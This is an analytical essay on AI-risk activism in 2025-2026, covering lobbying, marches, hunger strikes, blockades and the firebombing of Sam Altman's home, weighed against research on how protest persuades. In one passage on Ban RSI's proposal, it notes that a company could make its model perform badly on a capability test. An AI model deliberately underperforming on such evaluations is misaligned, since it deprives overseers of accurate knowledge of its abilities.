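PauseAI, which had already demonstrated over the same complaint, asked its members to email their MPs. On 29 August 2025 it published an open letter accusing Google of violating its commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 lawmakers signed the letter, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, along with four civil society organisations. According to TIME, the signatories included the former defence secretary Des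 Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Both also support ControlAI's statement, so the two groups drew partly on the same lawmakers.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The pledge to report a model's capabilities set no deadline, which gave the company some defence. Publishing a safety report a month after releasing the model arguably defeats the report's purpose, but it is hard to prove that the delay broke the pledge.

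*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) calls this tactic accountability politics. A weak group finds a powerful government or company's public promise, then exposes the gap between that promise and what the government or company did. For example, in 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, which included human rights commitments. Dissidents in Moscow then formed a group to record violations. They had no power over the Soviet government, but it had already accepted the standard they were using.

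The tactic suits groups with little standing because others can check the complaint for themselves. PauseAI could make its complaint without knowing more about Gemini than Google did, because it needed only the text of the pledge and the dates of the release and the model card. A lawmaker could easily have confirmed those dates, but would have struggled to notice that PauseAI's background paper for the letter used the highest result from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The paper claimed that half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, when the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question.

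Accountability politics cannot get a company to do more than it has promised, and a company that gets into trouble over a clear promise may make a vaguer one next time. The critic also needs an audience whose opinion matters to the company. It is unclear whether Google changed anything because of the letter.

ControlAI also uses this tactic in its statement, where it asks the government to deliver on "its promise" of regulation. But Labour has not kept that promise since taking office in July 2024, and few voters seem likely to punish it for that.

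### From signatures to a law

Lawmakers who sign a statement risk some embarrassment but don't have to do anything else. Those who make a speech have to defend the position in public. A bill gives opponents exact wording to attack, and only a law binds companies.

ControlAI's campaign has reached the third of these stages. Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, a peer urged ministers to recognise it as an extinction threat and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who according to Fortune is leading the campaign, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. The minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported in November that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports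 ControlAI, was about to open the debate.

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the steps towards it and require the government to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the softer statement by May. Sobel used a procedure that gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to propose a law. Such bills very rarely pass without government support, which the government refused to give. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were nonetheless exploring narrower measures.

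Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI, the most capable models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps. No law requires companies to report incidents or to give the AI Security Institute access to their models, so the institute tests models only when companies cooperate. The government also has no power to stop a release. General laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, can apply to AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes them as patchy and confused.

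The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has claimed that Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer says this is an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. It could also train the model in another country.

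The government's tone changed on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for international talks, among them rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, but did not announce a bill. ControlAI may have made it easier for him to say this by getting so many lawmakers to talk about the subject first. But in the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributes his position to a letter from the AI Security Institute and his conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic.

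### Briefing the US Congress

ControlAI has also tried its method in the United States and Canada. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. lgonza gives no figure for how many members then took a public position. Out-Law reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but this does not show that it was involved in the bill from Sanders and Casar. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about the same time, and the Canadian Parliament later held several hearings on superintelligence.

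Members of Congress probably need free help less than British MPs do, because they have more staff. Supporting ControlAI could also be riskier for them. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs to unseat politicians who stood in the way of AI development. But the president does not control the congressional timetable the way the British government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a few determined members of Congress may be able to do more with a draft bill than Sobel could.

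## Marches and rallies against AI companies

Campaigners can hold a march even when lawmakers refuse briefings from groups like ControlAI. A march also lets them show officials and journalists how many people share their fears, but this can backfire if turnout is low, and very few people turned up for most of PauseAI's history.

### The London marches

Two or three protesters stood outside the hall when Sam Altman spoke in London in May 2023, according to Future Humanism. PauseAI held protests around the world that October, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised another at Bletchley Park during the British government's summit. By early 2025, the largest protest by PauseAI's British branch had drawn fewer than 50 people, its director recalled in *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026).

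The first sizeable march took place on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in King's Cross. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Pull the Plug campaigns against harms AI is already causing and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop it.

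Estimates of the crowd varied widely. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller said that PauseAI tries to count peak attendance, and that even 300 was uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

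On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI marched in London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, calling for international regulation and a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, said that about 1,000 people came, most of them young. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gave the turnout only as "hundreds".

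Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led a march along much the same route. Jordan Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that hundreds of demonstrators walked behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The marchers wanted the government to regulate AI and halt the growth of data centres. The invitation in Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* also listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and harm to minorities, but not extinction.

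Miller estimated that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in late February would grow to about 710 by 21 November, so 1,000 people would have exceeded the trend and "hundreds" may have matched it. He warned against taking his estimate too seriously. Turnout depends heavily on how much work the organisers do, and about half the people at the February march had come with Pull the Plug.

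In one of Miller's scenarios for success, a million people march in Westminster. Getting there from 1,000 would take ten more doublings, or almost six years at the same rate. But Miller isn't counting on steady growth. In his scenario, an AI catastrophe short of extinction frightens the public, and PauseAI already has the volunteers and sign-up pages to turn that fear into a march.

### The American rallies

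Protests in the United States were smaller. On 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, protesters gathered at a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. The rally was part of a walkout in 50 cities and campuses organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit with founders from unions and civil rights groups.

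The best-known American protest took place on 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported more than 100. Coxon took part. Police arrested four people, including a founder of Stop AI, for blocking the doors, but the rally itself was lawful.

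A different crowd protested outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York that morning. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists at least nine groups, most of them concerned with climate, housing, war or economic inequality. One was ACT UP's New York chapter, whose speaker objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI. A community organiser said Anthropic was a threat, "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He expected AI shares to crash and wipe out people's pensions.

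### What the Anthropic protesters wanted to ban

The San Francisco protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Ban RSI, the campaign behind the rally, defines this as AI doing the work of building more powerful AI. The new system can do that work faster than the old one, so progress can speed up.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model, and each model speeds up research enough that the next takes two-thirds as long. The second would take 8 months, the third about 5 and the fourth about 4. At that rate, any number of models would fit into three years. In practice, chip shortages or the time that experiments take would probably slow progress before then. But people might still have only weeks to check a model before it began work on its successor.

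Ban RSI wants to prohibit large AI companies from using any model more powerful than today's for AI research, ideally under an international treaty. Companies would have to build safeguards into newer models to stop anyone, including their own staff, from using them for this purpose, and test that the safeguards worked. They could still use the models to monitor AI and to study safety in ways that clearly did not make AI more powerful. Ban RSI thinks AI would then keep improving at its current pace.

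This asks much less of companies than PauseAI's demand does, but it would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to measure whether a model was more powerful than those of late 2026, and Ban RSI admits that a company could make its model do badly on the test. Safety research can also make AI more powerful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it safer and also a better research assistant.

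The protesters could at least support their case with Anthropic's own words. Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* quoted the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that each version of its Claude models "assists in building the next" and mentioned concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone could check the quotations, as with PauseAI's complaint about Google.

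The demand also had some support in Congress from Representative Greg Casar, though there is no sign that the rally influenced him.

### How little money PauseAI has

PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on staff and activities. According to Miller, PauseAI Global, the international organisation, had paid for everything but could continue only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK then appealed for donations, saying its money would last about three months even if it spent as little as possible. PauseAI said PauseAI Global's own money would run out in October.

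PauseAI held its largest rally the following month, so it evidently found a way to continue. Volunteers help keep costs down, but when Miller wrote, only about 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would reliably come to an event when asked. If 1,000 people did march in November, most came from outside this group.

PauseAI US is legally separate and had revenue of $288,319 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue*. The AI industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, almost 350 times as much. PauseAI US cannot spend anything like that amount to get attention, so it depends on how officials and the public view its protests.

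### What makes a protest persuasive

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he abbreviated to WUNC. Sober behaviour or the presence of clergy and mothers with children can suggest worthiness. Matching badges and shared chants suggest unity. A full street shows numbers, and people show commitment when they turn out in bad weather or risk punishment.

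Elected officials have practical reasons to notice protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which Charles Tilly called WUNC. These are signs of how many voters care about an issue, who they are, what they want and whether they are likely to remember it at the next election. But Tilly thought WUNC was largely a performance, and protesters with little public support have a reason to look more popular than they are.

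In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian national and regional politicians. Each politician watched a television news item about a demonstration for fairer and faster treatment of asylum seekers. The researchers had made several versions in which the protesters appeared more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. The politicians then said how important they thought the issue was, what position they took on it and what they intended to do.

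The number of protesters and their unity persuaded the politicians most. The protesters' worthiness affected the politicians' position, and their commitment affected how important the politicians thought the issue was. The politicians' existing opinions strongly influenced their answers, but the researchers found no evidence that these opinions changed how they responded to the protest, which is encouraging for campaigners who face hostile politicians.

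The experiment is a limited guide for anyone planning an AI protest. It recorded what politicians said they intended to do, and they might not follow through. They also already knew that asylum was a major political issue, whereas many politicians have given little thought to losing control of AI. And because the experiment compared stronger protests with weaker ones, it does not show whether a small protest is better than none.

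Wouters studied ordinary Belgians in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) and added a fifth feature, diversity. A mixed crowd can help because more viewers see people like themselves in it and identify with the protesters. But diversity also makes the organisers' job harder, because people from different backgrounds often want different things, and a politician may see their variety as disunity.

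Better evidence about real votes comes from the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but had no other obvious link to local politics, so later differences were probably due to the size of the rally. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought the Republicans considerably more than one vote.

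This is good evidence that the size of a protest can change policy. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters, and its supporters could vote for candidates who shared their views in the following year's election. PauseAI has far fewer people and is strictly non-partisan, so a politician who ignores it has less to fear.

### Why it matters who turns up

The political scientist LaGina Gause argues in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) that legislators learn more from the same protest when it comes from people with few resources. Her theory is a version of costly signaling. Protesting takes time and money, so people do it only when they care enough to give these up, which is harder for the poor.

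Suppose a software engineer can take a paid day off to attend a rally, while a cleaner loses $120 in wages and pays $60 for childcare. The engineer's attendance shows only that she cares a little, but the cleaner's shows that the issue is worth at least $180 to her, which is probably a much larger share of her income than it would be of the engineer's. A legislator who wants to be re-elected should expect the cleaner to be more likely to base her vote on the issue.

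Gause tested this by comparing protests in the early 1990s with how members of the House of Representatives later voted. Legislators were more likely to support people who had protested than people who had not. Racial and ethnic minorities, low-income people and others with few resources gained more from protesting than white and affluent people did. She also found that online protest was less effective than protest in person, as the theory predicts, since signing a petition online takes almost no effort.

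These results are correlations, so other explanations are possible. Poorer groups may protest mainly when they have a good chance of winning, because they have few resources to spare. Legislators may also already know what affluent voters want from donations, letters and meetings, so they would learn less from those voters' protests.

PauseAI's lack of money doesn't give it the advantage Gause describes, because her theory is about the protesters' own resources. Nobody has published a survey of AI protesters' incomes, but many of those at the Anthropic rally seem to have known the AI industry well, and San Francisco's AI workers are among the best paid in the world. A legislator may learn less from a hundred such protesters giving up a Thursday morning than from a hundred care workers doing the same. Coxon is an exception, since he had given up a job and unvested shares. The illustrators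 at the February march were also protesting about a threat to their own living. One had spent six hours sewing a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything".

### How the 2026 protests compare

The table scores five of the year's protests on WUNC and on diversity. The scores are rough judgements based on press reports and organisers' accounts.

| Protest | Turnout | Worthiness | Unity | Numbers | Commitment | Diversity |
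|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | 300 at peak | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| OpenAI, 20 October | About 24 | High | Medium | Very low | Medium | Medium |
| Anthropic, 19 November | About 100 | Medium | High | Low | High | Low |
| London, 21 November | Hundreds to 1,000 | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| London, 5 December | Hundreds | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High |

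The three London marches score low on commitment because most people can easily give up a Saturday afternoon. A weekday walkout requires more sacrifice, and the Anthropic protesters stood in the rain on a Thursday. Their rally scores somewhat lower on worthiness because of the arrests. The December march was lawful, with no arrests by mid-afternoon, but its satirical heads were not the sober behaviour Tilly had in mind.

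If British politicians respond as the Belgian ones did, PauseAI's November march probably impressed them most, because it had the largest crowd and a single demand. But 1,000 people is a small turnout for London, where other causes have drawn much larger crowds. Transformer called the February turnout "tiny" by comparison.

The two camps that marched together in February held separate events in November and December. Together they could have drawn a larger and more varied crowd, but with a vaguer demand. At the February march, PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". He probably could not have been more specific. An illustrator who wants to be paid for her work and a programmer who fears extinction could both accept that demand, but a law that satisfied one might do nothing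 for the other.

It is hard to find anything these protests changed. Andy Burnham called for humans to stay in control of AI nine days after PauseAI marched to his door, but he did not credit campaigners for his position. No AI company announced a pause after the marches. The most visible result was publicity. AFP, the New York Times, the Guardian and other news organisations covered the Anthropic rally on a day when they might otherwise have written only about the share price.

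### Whether the Anthropic protest was too friendly

Some sympathisers thought the protesters had been too gentle. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026), an attendee praised the energy and turnout at a rally planned only a couple of days ahead, but complained that some signs made sense only to insiders. "What did METR see?" referred to an outside evaluator's report, partly redacted by Anthropic, on how fast the company's research was accelerating. Another sign reproached the company directly: "You said you wouldn't push the frontier".

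Tadepalli was most bothered by a speaker who shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that they meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). He thought a reporter would see a "family squabble" and conclude the danger could not be very urgent. When he helped organise a 2022 strike by graduate students at the University of California, he met many who liked their supervisors and feared upsetting them. He wrote that the strikers did not soften their message, and that the professors he spoke to understood it was not personal.

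The protesters had reasons to be polite. One told the journalist Michel Justen, whom Tadepalli quotes, that "we actually like these people", but thought that well-meaning people could still do great damage. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, called Anthropic's work extremely reckless but took care to describe how its staff see themselves. Raemon thought the staff knew how hard they were working on safety and felt that critics overgeneralized about them.

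The disagreement is partly about which audience matters more. Anthropic's researchers are expensive to replace and could put pressure on the company from inside, so it makes sense to address them in terms they respect. There is some evidence that activists were reaching them. Tadepalli quotes a New York Times article in which Dario Amodei urged staff to stop listening to outside activists after some had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models.

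But most people who see a protest see it on the news and don't know what METR is. The strike is also an imperfect comparison, because the graduate students could stop teaching, so the university had to deal with them whatever it thought of their tone, while Anthropic could ignore a hundred people on the pavement. Still, insider jokes have little value for either audience. The organisers could have used plain signs for the cameras and talked to Anthropic's employees separately.

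### Accusations of a manufactured panic

Opponents have questioned whether the protests reflect real public concern. After marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September, the conservative website Legal Insurrection ran an article headlined *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). The article put "protests" in quotation marks and called the marchers "a small but vocal contingent".

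Organised groups openly arrange these events. Miller wrote that attendance always rises with the work put into organising, and that one protest in February 2025 was small because he was busy. Nearly all protests depend on organising in this way. T-shirts are a standard way to show unity, but they can make a crowd look purposeful to a supporter and artificial to a critic.

A protest is misleading if the protesters don't believe its message or if someone pays them to attend. There is no evidence of either at the marches described here. If PauseAI UK spent its whole annual budget on paying 1,000 marchers, each would get £100. It is more plausible that wealthy donors helped create the wider concern about AI by funding research and advertising, but that would not make the marchers insincere.

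Exaggerating can make organisers easier to attack. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's "thousands" is at least several times higher than the march organisers' estimates. PauseAI's press release for the same event quoted the AI professor Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. PauseAI offered no evidence for this. The 2023 survey of AI researchers cannot confirm it, because it did not ask respondents to assume that anyone had built superintelligence.

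### Whether small protests display weakness

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a 2025 report by Social Change Lab, which researches protest. Social Change Lab found that most AI advocacy had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements could be well suited to AI because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably, and that they might be critical in making companies and politicians as cautious as the public wants.

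Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks AI groups can learn from the climate movement. Its members use very different tactics, from local campaigns to buying shares in energy companies, but they agree on the goal of limiting warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal. Rogers suggested that the groups could meet regularly to look for one, though she was not sure they would ever agree. Later research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, so a campaign about them might unite more people than one about extinction.

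The writer Anton Leicht opposes building any mass movement. He expects simplistic ideas to dominate it and lead to demands for unworkable policies, and he fears that officials will associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly thinks many opponents of AI are badly informed about data centres' use of water. Groups like ControlAI have the most to lose if Leicht is right, because their access depends on lawmakers taking them seriously.

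Even people who favour protest admit that turnout has been a problem. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said its protests were often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, who later went on hunger strike, concluded after a brief PauseAI protest that one day of demonstrating would never put pressure on a company.

A small crowd can also undermine polling evidence of public support. In a 2023 poll by ControlAI and YouGov, 60% of people in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. An official who has seen this poll and then sees a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind may conclude that most supporters of a ban do not care enough to spend an afternoon protesting. The protest may then leave the official less sympathetic to the campaign than before.

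Speaking outside Anthropic, Coxon offered a more hopeful explanation for the turnout. He said that for every person there, hundreds of thousands more would have come if they had known what was happening, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市当天遭抗议，前研究员考克森呼吁禁止AI递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the San Francisco Standard. With a hundred people present, that would mean tens of millions of absent supporters. Turnout alone can't show whether people stayed away because they didn't know about the danger or didn't care enough.

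Officials also judge turnout against what they expected. A hundred people in the rain at two days' notice is respectable for a new campaign, but two dozen outside OpenAI was a poor result for a national walkout that organisers had months to prepare. Groups that can't yet draw a large crowd may do better to keep their first events local or call them something other than a march, and to hold a large public demonstration only when they expect enough people. Ban RSI instead chose to keep up its momentum by calling its next rally for Monday 7 December at the California State Capitol in Sacramento, less than three weeks after the first.

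## Blockades, hunger strikes and the attack on Sam Altman's home

A few people can block a door or refuse food, so these tactics appeal to campaigners who cannot draw a large crowd. Stop AI's blockades were civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence to make a political point. Hunger strikes are usually legal and harm only the striker. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was a violent crime. No AI risk group has defended it, but critics blamed the whole movement for it.

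### Stop AI's blockades

Members of Stop AI began blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in October 2024. On 22 February 2025 they chained the front doors shut and sat in front until police took some of them away. The offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, so the blockade can hardly have slowed OpenAI down. The activists wanted attention. The three defendants, Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, readily admitted obstructing the company and said they were going to trial to publicise their cause.

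Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science for more than 40 years, said she was willing to go to jail too. Few insincere people would do this, so the blockades are good evidence that the activists believed what they were saying.

Stop AI hoped the trial would be the first to ask a jury about the threat of extinction. A member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn, then 68, on four counts, including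 trespassing and unlawful assembly, as Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The jurors had to decide whether Kaufmyn had broken the law, so the verdict is weak evidence of what they thought about AI.

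Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. But the group has been hostile to much of the field that shares his fears. Transformer describes a Stop AI protester jumping on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and calling the speaker, who chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer. Insulting possible allies will make it harder for the group to gain credibility from their support.

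### Two hunger strikes outside Anthropic

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei had not responded when Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days, saying his "body was beginning to shut down". Michaël Trazzi's strike outside Google DeepMind in London had already ended.

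Elliot Callender, 22, began a second strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the rally against its share sale. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, mentions some very large demands, including that Anthropic stop developing AI and that it spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender also asked the company to put a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Anthropic could do that without waiting for its competitors, and it had already told investors about existential risk in its prospectus.

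A second person joined Callender the next day, and several others sat with them at a Thanksgiving table with empty plates. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

Even sympathisers disagree about whether hunger strikes work. One commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* wrote in response to Reichstadter's strike that a hunger striker can hope either to coerce an opponent or to get public attention. The commenter ruled out coercion and thought attention unlikely because the public did not yet care much about AI safety. The objection about attention was weaker by November 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

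The same commenter thought the strike looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. Costly signals in general have this problem, because an extreme sacrifice can convince people that a speaker is sincere but also make them doubt the speaker's judgement, and credibility requires both sincerity and good judgement. Callender promised to stop if certain health measures fell below preset limits. That makes the sacrifice smaller, but it may also reassure an audience that the striker is thinking clearly.

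### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack followed. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a fellow member. The group said it feared he would get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, and that it had warned the authorities and the companies. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he had missed a hearing in the blockade case. Kirchner posted that he was no longer associated with Stop AI. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

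If Stop AI's account is right, its members acted as a responsible group should, even though it did them some harm. But they also had to say publicly that a founder of their nonviolent organisation might be about to shoot someone.

### The firebombing of Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

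*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports the allegations in the federal complaint against the suspect. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He allegedly wrote in it that he had to commit a crime himself to prove he was sincere.

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. In May he pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and attempted arson charges, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and she has called the case a "property crime, at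 best".

On 8 July a judge set 19 August as the date for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama's diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that his lawyers were not seeking it at the time. No verdict has been reported.

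### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said he had no role in the group. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said he had never got further in the joining process.

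Stop AI said that he had introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to the group, he stopped posting after receiving "a firm 'yes'".

Both groups had an interest in playing down the connection, but they gave details that investigators could check against the forums' records. They said he had used forums that anyone could join, and that neither group had given him a job or a task. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" elsewhere, in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

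### Who critics blamed

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* also quotes Jenkins, who asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences.

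Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI risk advocates, told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but said apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody tells them to attack anyone.

This is plausible, since a person who expects everyone to die soon has a motive that others lack. But a huge number of people have heard these warnings, and almost none have attacked anyone. Moreno-Gama may have joined the forums because he was already frightened, and his illness, if his lawyer is right, may matter more than anything he read there. Weiss-Blatt's argument would also apply to AI executives, several of whom have warned of extinction. Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified",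 though he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Most advocates rejected the blame. Elmore, who was representing her group at a peaceful demonstration in Washington that week, said critics had "really smeared" it. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community but said that preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, told others worried about AI to stop calling its developers murderers and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves, even if they thought it was true. He defended saying that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect and not an accusation of a crime.

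thezvi also collected posts that put advocates in an impossible position. Their writers argued that anyone who truly expected extinction would use violence, so advocates who condemned it must be lying. Nate Soares replied to a related argument that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". A person can fear extinction and still think that killing people is wrong, and that it would not stop a company with thousands of employees and several competitors.

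The Bayesian arithmetic used earlier for resignations supports Soares here. Suppose one sincere believer in 10,000 would commit violence and no insincere person would. If a listener thought a speaker had a 30% chance of being sincere, learning that the speaker had never attacked anyone should lower that estimate only to 29.998%.

### What disruption does to support for a cause

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff and the sociologist Robb Willer tested how people react to extreme protests. They counted a protest as extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. In six experiments, they told some participants about moderate protests and others about extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion.

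Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Their politics made little difference. Participants tended to see the extreme acts as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and less willing to identify with them. But the same acts can also win publicity and put pressure on institutions.

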